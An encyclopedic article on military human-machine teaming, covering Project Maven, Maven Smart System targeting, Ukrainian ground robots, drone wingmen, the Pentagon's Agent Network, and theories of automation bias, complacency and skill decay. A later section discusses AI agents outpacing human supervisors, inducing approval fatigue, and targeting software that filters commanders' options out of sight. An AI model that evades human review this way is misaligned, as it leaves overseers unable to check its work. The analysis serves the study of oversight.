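# Human-machine teaming in military operations and the risks of offloading cognitive tasks to AI

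## What a military human-machine team is

A military human-machine team is a group of people and machines that share a task and depend on each other's work to complete it. The machine can be a robot, an uncrewed aircraft or a program running on a server. Armed forces have automated parts of their work for generations. Over the past decade, they have also begun to give software much of the looking, comparing and recommending, while people supervise the software, judge its output and take over when it fails. Officers and researchers disagree about how well people do this, and about whether handing the tedious work to software makes them worse at it.

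There is no agreed definition of a human-machine team. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence department, defines the term strictly, requiring two-way communication, roles that shift as the task changes, and a shared understanding of the situation and of each other's intentions. It objects that looser definitions cover almost anything, and gives the example of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), which describes such teams as the "effective integration of humans and machines" into fighting systems. Under that description, a drone operator and software that recognises vehicles would count as a team. The Swiss study prefers a continuum from tool through collaboration to team, and places Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to mark objects in drone video, somewhere between tool and collaboration.

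Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, define a team more broadly, requiring only people, machines, interaction between them and an interface for that interaction. They count Project Maven as a full example. This broader definition is more useful for studying reliability, because a person can stop checking even a very simple program, and the result is the same whether or not the program has a model of its user's intentions.

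### Remote control, tools and weapons that act alone

Even the broad meaning excludes plain tools. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, distinguish a team from a tool by its feedback loop. A gun crew knows what an artillery piece will do, and the gun produces no information of its own that the crew must take into account. A drone that classifies what it sees does produce such information. The operator's orders limit what the drone does, and the operator's next decision may depend on the drone's output.

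Under pure remote control that loop is missing too, because the operator controls every move over a radio link. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that continuous control needs bandwidth and that an enemy can jam the link. A platform that can do more by itself needs less control and copes better when an enemy disrupts radio signals. This puts steady pressure on militaries to move from steering machines to supervising them.

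Weapons that act alone are at the far end of the spectrum. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the three American categories. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. A weapon's category depends on more than its technical capabilities. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

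Full autonomy, as Kaushal and colleagues use the term, means that no person intervenes after design and launch. A human-machine team may contain autonomous parts, but a person still depends on their output. For weapons, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so on its face it does not cover a program that only marks objects in video, even if somebody later orders a strike on one of them. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

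Such programs are decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Some search imagery or merge reports. Others draft courses of action, which are proposed plans for reaching a commander's goal. They usually draft several at a time so that staff can compare them.

### Physical and cognitive work

Physical work includes carrying, digging, flying and steering. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, for example, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because a manual correction makes a crash more likely. For those few seconds the pilot has no physical task but still has the mental task of monitoring the launch. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the Navy's flight manual, under which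 the pilot should "remain out of the loop but should closely monitor the catapult sequence".

Cognitive offloading is giving a machine mental work that a person would otherwise do, such as searching, remembering, comparing, drafting or judging. For example, intelligence analysts watch drone video and note down vehicles, people and weapons. If software does the first search and draws a box around each object it detects, the analyst has offloaded part of the work and kept the rest. Some authors use the term only for delegation that has gone too far, but the neutral sense is better because it leaves open whether a particular case of offloading was a good idea.

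Failures in the two kinds of work differ in how easy they are to notice. A pilot whose aircraft sinks off the bow knows at once that something is wrong, but an analyst whose software has missed a vehicle sees a normal-looking picture in which that vehicle has no box around it.

### Why the tedious work goes first

Project Maven shows the reasons unusually clearly because the officials who started it explained them publicly. The first reason was the volume of data. In the founding memorandum of April 2017, the US Department of Defense described an "enormous volume of data" that it wanted to turn into usable intelligence, and named the analysis of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State as the first task. An official department article later that year described a workforce facing millions of hours of video and said the immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of object.

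Fatigue was another problem. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, then the Pentagon's director of defense intelligence, said that analysts were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time and doing much the same work as photographic interpreters in the Second World War (BigDATAwire, 2017). He also said that they spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks connected with watching video (Government Executive, *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*, 2017). An analyst who saw something of interest typically typed it into a spreadsheet by hand. Shanahan said in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* that adding 1,000 analysts to solve the problem was "neither realistic nor feasible".

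Danger is a stronger reason to use machines for physical work than for cognitive work. Bomb disposal is the standard example, and the old phrase about robots taking the "dull, dirty, and dangerous" jobs covers both tedium and risk. An analyst at a desk in the United States faces little danger. Speed is a reason to use machines for both kinds of work. A commander can act on news of a moving target that arrives within minutes, but by the next day it is often too late.

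Another reason to divide the work is that machines tend to do better than people at tasks that involve very large amounts of data, precision and constant repetition, while people do better when an object's meaning depends on its surroundings. Kaushal and colleagues expect that handing over the repetitive work will free people's limited attention for understanding the enemy and planning, and Shanahan hoped for the same. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on attention going where the planners want it to go, and on the software's marks being no harder to judge for someone who has stopped doing the search.

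Before Project Maven began, outside experts advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-heavy problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sorting video looked like such a problem. The programme now shares its name with the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets, built by Palantir. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran to speed up targeting. An error in marking an object can do far more harm in targeting than in the task the advisers had in mind.

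### How reliance goes wrong

Suppose an analyst on a night shift is reviewing video of a town and the roads around it. Software has boxed and labelled the objects it recognises. She confirms or rejects each label, adds anything the software missed, and passes the result to the officers who plan operations.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher, and the analyst confirms the label although a careful look at the picture would show bales of hay. In an omission error, a person fails to act or check because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software puts no box round a mortar half hidden under a tree, and the analyst moves on, though she might well have found it if she had been searching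 the picture herself.

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. After three weeks of good labels, the analyst glances at each box for a second and no longer looks at the empty parts of the frame. On most nights this does no harm, because it leads to an error only when the software is wrong. A record free of mistakes therefore does not prove that anyone was checking.

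Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is the rejection of machine advice that is at least as good as one's own judgement. If the software once labelled a cow as a person, the analyst may start to ignore its boxes and review the video by eye. At four in the morning, she then misses two vehicles that the software had marked correctly. The armed force has paid for a system that she doesn't use, yet an observer may even think she is conscientious because she does all the work herself.

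The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following a machine when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. The analyst would need to know, for instance, that the labels are dependable for vehicles on open roads in daylight but poor for people under trees at dusk, and direct her effort accordingly. Avoiding too much reliance doesn't guarantee that she will avoid too little, or the reverse. Kahn and colleagues observe that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that someone without the bias may be well calibrated rather than averse.

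Two other terms describe changes that occur over years. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. For example, an analyst who once read raw video quickly finds that she has become slow at it when the software goes down. Failure to acquire skill means never learning a task because a machine did it during the years of training, as with a recruit who has only seen video that software has marked with boxes. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because refresher training assumes that the person once had the skill.

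### Three expectations

The most common expectation is that people will rely on the machine too much. Legal and policy scholars have warned that carelessly introduced decision-support systems could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of output. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Within the armed forces' own literature, the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which a leader assumes a quick answer has already been checked and moves on.

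Kahn and colleagues give several reasons why officers might be especially prone to this. The pace of combat presses them to delegate. Those who know their own limits may defer to a system that is supposed to be more accurate. Many lack the technical training to recognise where it is weak. Its errors are also hard to spot, because when current AI fails, it often produces something plausible but false. These are good grounds for concern, but they are arguments about how pressure would be expected to affect attention, not measurements of the effect.

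Others expect people to rely on AI too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) considers research on algorithm aversion alongside work on automation bias. The research on aversion suggests that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise, and few decisions have higher stakes than a strike. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) carries the abstract of a study that reports strong aversion, above all where many bystanders could die, and contrasts this finding with the common fear of automation bias. Nurkin and Siegel, who advocate adoption, think operators have to build trust through experiment before they will use machines properly. Rickli and colleagues add that the opacity of advanced AI can itself put people off.

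The remaining expectation is that AI will change little in how reliably people judge, because armed forces know how to manage complicated equipment. Kahn comes closest to this view. She treats AI as a normal technology, the next step in a line that runs from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War through laser-guided bombs to satellite guidance, each of which took work away from the operator. Armed forces can test equipment, write procedures and drill users to a degree that few civilian employers can match. She calls automation bias the chief danger in human-machine teams but argues that institutions can contain it. In a later article, she, Horowitz and Samotin draw a testable prediction from part of this argument. If military education works as intended, cadets at the US Military Academy should show less automation bias, and less aversion, than comparable civilians.

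Counting the analyst's mistakes is not enough to choose between these expectations. In an invented example with no false labels, an analyst working alone finds 60 of the 100 objects in a night's video. With software that marks 75 objects, she confirms them all but finds only 5 of the remaining 25, where on her own she would have found 15. She is relying on the software too much, yet the team still finds 80 objects instead of 60. On another night, dust and bad light mean the software marks only 20. If she still finds one in five of the rest, the team finds 36, well below the 60 she used to find without the software.

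## How physical and cognitive work is divided in fielded systems

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that still helps describe who does what in a human-machine team. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

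Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier drawn up a scale that rated a system's automation from one to ten. A single rating doesn't show which tasks the machine does and which it leaves to people. A radar that finds aircraft by itself but leaves the firing to its crew could score about the same as an autopilot that holds a course the pilot has chosen, although the radar crew must decide whether to fire and the pilot mostly has to keep watch. Later critics objected to the scale's assumption that a person loses control whenever a machine gains it.

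Parasuraman and his colleagues meant their model to guide designers. They proposed judging whether to automate a stage mainly by the effect on the operator's mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that designers can and must choose how much of the work the machine and the person each do.

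### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots mostly automate the acting stage. These small vehicles take ammunition, water and food to the front line and bring wounded soldiers back. They carry 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). In early 2026, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in the ministry's *Over 7,000 missions in January* that robots had evacuated soldiers only sporadically just six months earlier.

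Monthly missions by Ukraine's ground robots grew about tenfold in eleven months, from 2,931 in November 2025 (Kabachynskyi, 2026, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*) to more than 30,000 in October 2026 (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Robots handle roughly 80 percent of front-line logistics, according to Small Wars Journal. A colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the figure at 70 percent in his brigade.

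The operator usually steers the robot from cover through its camera, so a person still observes, judges and decides. A second machine can take over part of the information gathering. Small Wars Journal describes one defensive operation in which a robot with a heavy machine gun held a position while a drone overhead detected enemy movement and sent targeting data to the robot's remote operator.

The published totals count missions, not operators, so they don't show how many robots each person handles. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* shows that the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If those counts line up with the ministry's totals for January and May (14,059 in May), each unit ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. The growth in missions seems to have come from more units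 adopting robots, with no sign that each operator was handling more of them.

A single robot can take up many hours of an operator's time. One Ukrainian unit used a Termit supply robot for 18 trips in a month, and the Lowy Institute reports that it spent 88.5 hours moving, or nearly five hours a trip. Anyone steering it the whole way spends those hours watching a video feed, which is much the same work that the Pentagon wanted Project Maven to take off its analysts.

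Robot-only attacks are at an early stage. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. When many robots fail, people may have to take back the physical work. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). That figure is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 in late November.

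### Attack drones and uncrewed wingmen

The pilot of a small attack drone with automatic terminal guidance flies it to the area by video, analyses the footage to find and choose a target, and marks the target on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object and steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming or low ground often breaks the radio link.

One pilot still flies one drone at a time, but has to be sure of the target earlier, when marking it and handing over control. At that point the drone is further away, and the pilot has a smaller picture of the target than a pilot who steers all the way in. If the link then drops, nobody can call the drone off. Automating only the acting stage has therefore made the choosing stage harder, even though the same person still formally makes the choice.

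The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters. Each one flies itself, while a person in a fighter or elsewhere gives it tasks. According to *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024), players in wargames often used such aircraft as decoys and jammers, or had them switch on radars and other emitters that would reveal the aircraft's position. A commander might expect to lose the aircraft in any of these jobs.

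The planned ratio of uncrewed aircraft to fighters is modest. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the U.S. Air Force secretary, described a planning figure of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, two for each of 500 fighters. Demonstrations have started with fewer drones per fighter. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a cockpit tablet to command one MQ-20 Avenger drone, according to its manufacturer, General Atomics.

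### From driver to monitor

A fighter pilot with two uncrewed wingmen has to keep track of three aircraft while flying one of them. She no longer steers the other two, but she has to know where they are, how much fuel they have and whether they are still doing what she asked. She also has to notice when one of them needs a new task, quite possibly when flying her own aircraft requires the most attention. Handing over physical work has given her more cognitive work, and of a different kind. The same would happen to a Ukrainian driver whose robot became able to follow a road unaided and who was then given three more robots to watch.

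Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, try to capture this trade in a computer model whose quantities push one another up and down over time. One of its equations describes how fast a person's mental load, *C*, changes:

*dC/dt = θ₁·TR − θ₂·(1 − U)*

*TR* is the rate at which new tasks arrive, *U* is the machine's level of authority, and the two *θ* terms weight the two parts. Maathuis and Cools describe the second part as the relief that automation brings, but as printed it has the opposite effect. When *U* rises, *(1 − U)* shrinks, so less is subtracted from the total and the load grows faster. This effect is consistent with another loop in the model, in which more machine authority leads to more supervision, reviews and requests for explanation.

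The model also has a safety loop. When the load passes a threshold, the machine's authority falls and new tasks arrive more slowly. Cutting the machine's authority without slowing new tasks could hand work back to someone who already has too much of it, but an enemy may not allow the slowdown. Maathuis and Cools ran their simulation on an invented scenario with starting values they had chosen, so it can't be used to determine how many aircraft a pilot can watch.

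### Maven from image to approved target

In the cognitive systems, machines take over earlier stages of the work. Maven Smart System now covers nearly the whole process from image to strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that process, drawing on official demonstrations and company documents.

The software first brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

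Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels and remain responsible for them. An object that passes review can be added to a shared target board with a click. According to *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026), the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used Target Workbench, one of Maven's tools, to rank threats and send validated targets to the people who plan fires.

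An algorithm then helps the user choose how to strike by proposing and ranking the available aircraft or other weapons, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors, all within the same program. In the four-stage model, software does nearly all the gathering and a first pass at the analysis. It also does a good part of the choosing by ranking the options, although a person makes the selection and gives the command.

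The software's ranking favours factors that are easy to measure. According to RUSI's commentary, decision-support systems tend to privilege measures over judgements. Time, distance and fuel are easy to measure, but it is harder to quantify whether a market next to the target will be busy at noon. A user who knows about the market may overrule the ranking, but nothing in the ranking would prompt her to consider it.

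People also do a lot of checking outside this sequence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. For fixed sites, the US military keeps lists that analysts have built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looks wrong. Albergotti's sources blame human errors in that older process for the strike on a school in Minab. The yellow boxes don't help with such an error unless someone asks for the comparison.

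Analysts' daily work has changed more than the formal division of tasks suggests. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that analysts before Maven typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, longer than the shifts Lieutenant General Shanahan had described in 2017. Stanley wrote in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven's engineers wanted software to sift the video and alert analysts when an object of interest appeared. Analysts now mostly respond to alerts instead of searching the video themselves, which is less taxing but more open to omission errors.

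Ryseff suggests dividing the search differently, with software trained to find what people miss. Developers often train it on whatever is easiest to detect, which people may already find well enough. In his example, a model that finds only a few roadside bombs helps the team more than one that finds many, provided that people would always miss those few. The number of correct detections is therefore a poor measure of how much a system helps.

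By September 2026, this division of work applied to more than 100,000 Maven users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). NATO announced in August that its own version had reached full operational capability, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Harper also quotes Stanley as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Under the official division of work, a person had to approve every one of those targets, or about 340 a day.

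### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, launched Agent Network, which extends automation further into the choosing stage. An agent here is a program that carries out a series of tasks for a user with little direction. The department's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology.

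The release also states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The commander therefore makes the formal decision, but the software has already done much of the selection by choosing which developments in the intelligence feeds to report and which responses to propose. She doesn't see the options it left out. A human staff also filters options, but its members can explain why they dropped one and may have argued about it in front of her.

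A commander who receives options within seconds doesn't have to decide within seconds, and could spend the time saved checking them. The release includes a promise of rigorous testing and oversight but no minimum time for review. Supervision may also be hard to organise. An intelligence security official from outside the programme says in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that keeping track of how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

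### Language models and paperwork

Most of the cognitive work that armed forces hand over to AI has little to do with targets. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official platform for general-purpose language models, first offered Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more models became available on 31 August 2026. According to Reid, such models help a staff search for information, summarise reports, draft orders, compare alternatives and build briefings. In the four-stage model, these tasks are gathering and analysis, with some drafting of choices. The user is supposed to read the result before anyone acts on it.

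By May 2026 the platform had more than 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, according to Stanley's statement to Congress. It had trained just over 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users. Stanley's examples of the agents' work range from searching the US legal code to giving real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Wrong advice on whether an attack is lawful can cost lives, a far more serious result than the time lost to a poor summary of a procurement rule, but users may receive both in the same chat window and in equally confident prose.

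Other offices are handing whole jobs to AI. The Pentagon moved a search tool for its own policies onto the platform in June, according to a notice from its digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026). In October it announced a trial in which AI will help manage classified and other sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026). An Army cyber task force has been "mapping out" an entire protection team made up of agents, including the network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

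It is less clear how much any of this has changed daily work. Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that if a revolution in white-collar automation is under way, "you wouldn’t know it at the Pentagon". User totals don't show how much has changed, because they may count someone who asked for one summary in March the same as someone who drafts every order with a model.

### The running estimate

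The running estimate, the basic unit of staff work, shows the division more exactly. It is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field, such as intelligence or supply. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe it as how a section turns raw information into judgement that a commander can use, and they think the use of AI should start there. For a logistics section that tracks fuel, the work might divide as follows.

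| Stage | The section's work | What software can take over | What the officer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collect fuel reports from each battalion | Pull in the reports and update the total | Chase missing or doubtful reports |
| Analysing | Work out how long the fuel will last | Recalculate after every report | Judge whether the assumptions still fit the plan |
| Choosing | Compare a resupply convoy with a delay to the attack | Draft and rank the options | Recommend one and defend it to the commander |
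| Acting | Write and send the order | Draft the order | Check it and answer for it |

Suppose a brigade's reports show 60,000 litres of fuel, and it uses 15,000 a day. The brigade plans to attack in three days, and fighting will burn 25,000 a day. By these figures, it will have 15,000 litres left when the attack starts, enough for about 14 hours. But one battalion's report is out of date and includes 10,000 litres that its vehicles have already burned, so the brigade will start with 5,000 litres, which will last less than five hours.

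If a battalion's report is out of date, software that uses it will give a wrong estimate even though the arithmetic is correct. A captain who calls the battalions every evening may know that this one always reports late. Collecting the figures by hand is tedious, but it teaches her which ones to doubt. If she receives a finished estimate instead, she has less reason to ask. Good software could flag the report's age, and might well do so more dependably than a tired captain, but only if its designers anticipated late reports.

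### Smaller headquarters

If software can maintain running estimates, a headquarters may need fewer people to produce them. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) proposed replacing the 200-year-old "Napoleonic" staff system with smaller command teams that use AI agents. Richards and Arrington, encouraged partly by Air Force planning sprints, would cut more selectively. They would reduce the staff who produce information but keep most of those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. Most of the cuts would come from jobs such as combining intelligence and maintaining estimates, and the remaining officers would be more expert on average.

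One argument for a smaller headquarters is that it is harder to find and so more likely to survive. It takes up less ground, sends out fewer radio signals and can disperse. Reid is also concerned about the people who remain, and wants the Army to draw a "competence line" around what soldiers must still be able to do unaided.

Richards and Arrington raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that spare people help a headquarters keep working when the enemy cuts its network links or it loses a section chief in the middle of a crisis. A small staff may not have enough people to absorb such a loss, and they see little difference between an efficient headquarters and one with single points of failure. The risks are also connected, because jamming disables the software just when the section most needs the analysts it no longer has. An army that loses its supply robots can put soldiers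 back into trucks fairly quickly, but replacing an experienced intelligence section takes much longer.

They therefore want the Pentagon to test different staff designs at one headquarters before it changes the rest. The results would depend heavily on the test conditions. Working software and clean data should almost guarantee that a smaller staff looks good, so it would be more useful to compare the designs on days when the testers switch the software off.

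## Theories of how offloading weakens supervision

If a military staff performs badly after testers switch off its software, there are two likely reasons. Its officers may have lost track of the situation earlier that day because the software was following it for them, or they may have lost the skill to do the work, which usually happens over years. Theories of offloading address both problems, and the best known predates today's AI by decades.

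### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most later writers start from the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

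Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system, and they no longer get it when the system does the work. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. Mental skills fade too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens.

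An operator who takes over suddenly from a machine also has no time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing. People who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. By the time they took over, they had predictions and partly made decisions in mind, as well as the current readings. Similarly, a logistics captain whose software fails during an attack can phone the battalions for new fuel figures, but she needs longer to work out what they mean for the next day's plan.

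A person usually has to take over from an automated system because something has gone wrong. The operator then needs above-average skill and a lighter workload, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

Monitoring the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

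People give a computer a task because it can weigh more factors than they can, and do it faster. The person supervising it therefore can't follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An officer looking at Maven's ranked list of aircraft is in roughly this position.

If Bainbridge is right, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators step in least often and so get the least practice on the job. She also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An armed force that brings in new software should then see good supervision for some years, from people who learned the work by hand, and worse supervision once they leave. Good early results would therefore be weak evidence of how well later operators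 will supervise the software.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make the problem worse. The user has her own goal to pursue while she supervises, and the agent produces plans and intermediate steps faster than she can read them. It also asks for permission so often that she starts approving requests without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues raise another possibility, which didn't arise in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later versions to repeat the agent's errors.

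### Attention and rare errors

In Bainbridge's account, operators stop noticing things because too little is happening. By contrast, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

Suppose the night-shift analyst has to answer messages and write a report as well as check the software's boxes. The messages and the report won't get done without her, but the boxes appear whether or not she looks at them, so she saves effort by checking them less carefully. Nothing goes wrong on most nights, so she learns to treat this as safe. Automation bias can have the same cause. She may not look at the raw video, or she may look straight at the hay bales without taking them in.

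If this account is right, supervision should be worst when the supervisor is busy with other tasks, such as during a hectic battle, and should improve when those tasks are removed. Supervision could also be poor on a quiet night, but for a different reason.

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare, even for someone who is paying attention. Suppose that a wrong label looks odd to an analyst 80 percent of the time and a correct one 2 percent of the time. If one label in ten is wrong, about four out of five odd-looking labels are wrong, so it makes sense for her to stop at each one. If one label in a thousand is wrong, only about one odd-looking label in 26 is wrong. She will probably conclude, correctly, that odd-looking labels are usually fine, and so let the wrong one through. Inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking very accurate output can cost more than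 checking mediocre output, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026).

People also have less reason to check when errors are rare. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who reviews an AI's output. The final result is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake, with probability *p*, and the worker misses it, so the worker's effort matters only in a share *p* of cases. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays a fixed sum for each correct item, the payment needed to keep the worker checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. When errors fall from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, that minimum rises tenfold. More elaborate schemes have the same problem if they reward only accuracy. A commander who judges analysts only by the mistakes that come to light gives them a similar incentive, even though armies don't pay analysts per correct item.

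If people check less by choice, high stakes ought to make them check more. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking of AI agents to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described being more "mindless" when rushing. But participants didn't notice some of their lapses at the time, so choice can't explain all of them. An officer approving strikes in a hurry has a strong reason to check but little time to do it.

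### How many errors get through

An illustration with invented numbers shows when a better machine makes a worse team. Software labels *N* objects and gets a share *r* of them right. A reviewer then catches a share *c* of its mistakes. The number of errors that get through is

*N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

Software that is 99 percent accurate makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 objects, and a careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of the mistakes lets 10 through. If the error rate halves, so that *r* is 0.995, the software makes only 50 mistakes. But if the reviewer relaxes and catches just 30 percent of them, 35 get through, more than three times as many as before. If the software then improves to 99.9 percent accuracy, it makes 10 mistakes, and the same relaxed reviewer lets 7 through, fewer than at the start.

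Halving the software's errors gains nothing if the reviewer then misses twice the share of them. This can easily happen with a good reviewer, because catching 80 percent of errors instead of 90 percent doubles the share missed. A reviewer who already misses 70 percent can't do twice as badly, so complacency can do the most harm in teams that check well. It matters much less once the software is very accurate. Over 10,000 decisions, software that is 99.9 percent accurate lets through 10 errors with no review, the same number as 99 percent accurate software with a reviewer who catches 90 percent. The risk is greatest when software is accurate enough for people to relax but still needs them to check it.

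The number of objects processed, *N*, also seldom stays the same. If new software halves the error rate but lets the team process three times as many objects, a reviewer who is as careful as before lets through 50% more errors.

The formula omits correct labels that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and it gives the same weight to a mistake about an empty shed as to one about a school. The mistakes that remain after an improvement may also be the hardest for anyone to see, in which case *c* falls even though the reviewer is trying just as hard.

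The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans model a similar trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation that needs its people to make an effort is more likely to leave the decision to them and to spend less on the AI's reliability. In Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with a better AI assessed job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

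### When lost skill matters

The same difficulty appears in a model of skill. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people gain skill by dealing with the machine's failures and lose it when they leave the work to the machine. To keep their skill from falling, they must stay engaged in at least this share of the work:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the machine's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures, and *γ* is how fast unused skill erodes. If *γ* is a tenth of *φ* and the machine fails in one case out of five, people must work through a third of the cases themselves. With the same ratio but a failure rate of one in a hundred, they must work through 91 percent, because they have so few failures to learn from. In the article's example, radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine, which would leave little reason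 to buy it.

That result assumes that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where they learn something from actively checking output that turns out to be correct. It notes that the required share still rises as the machine improves, unless people learn exactly as much from a correct case as from a failure, but the rise can be very small. If they learn half as much from a correct case, the required share in the example above rises only from 14 percent to 17 percent.

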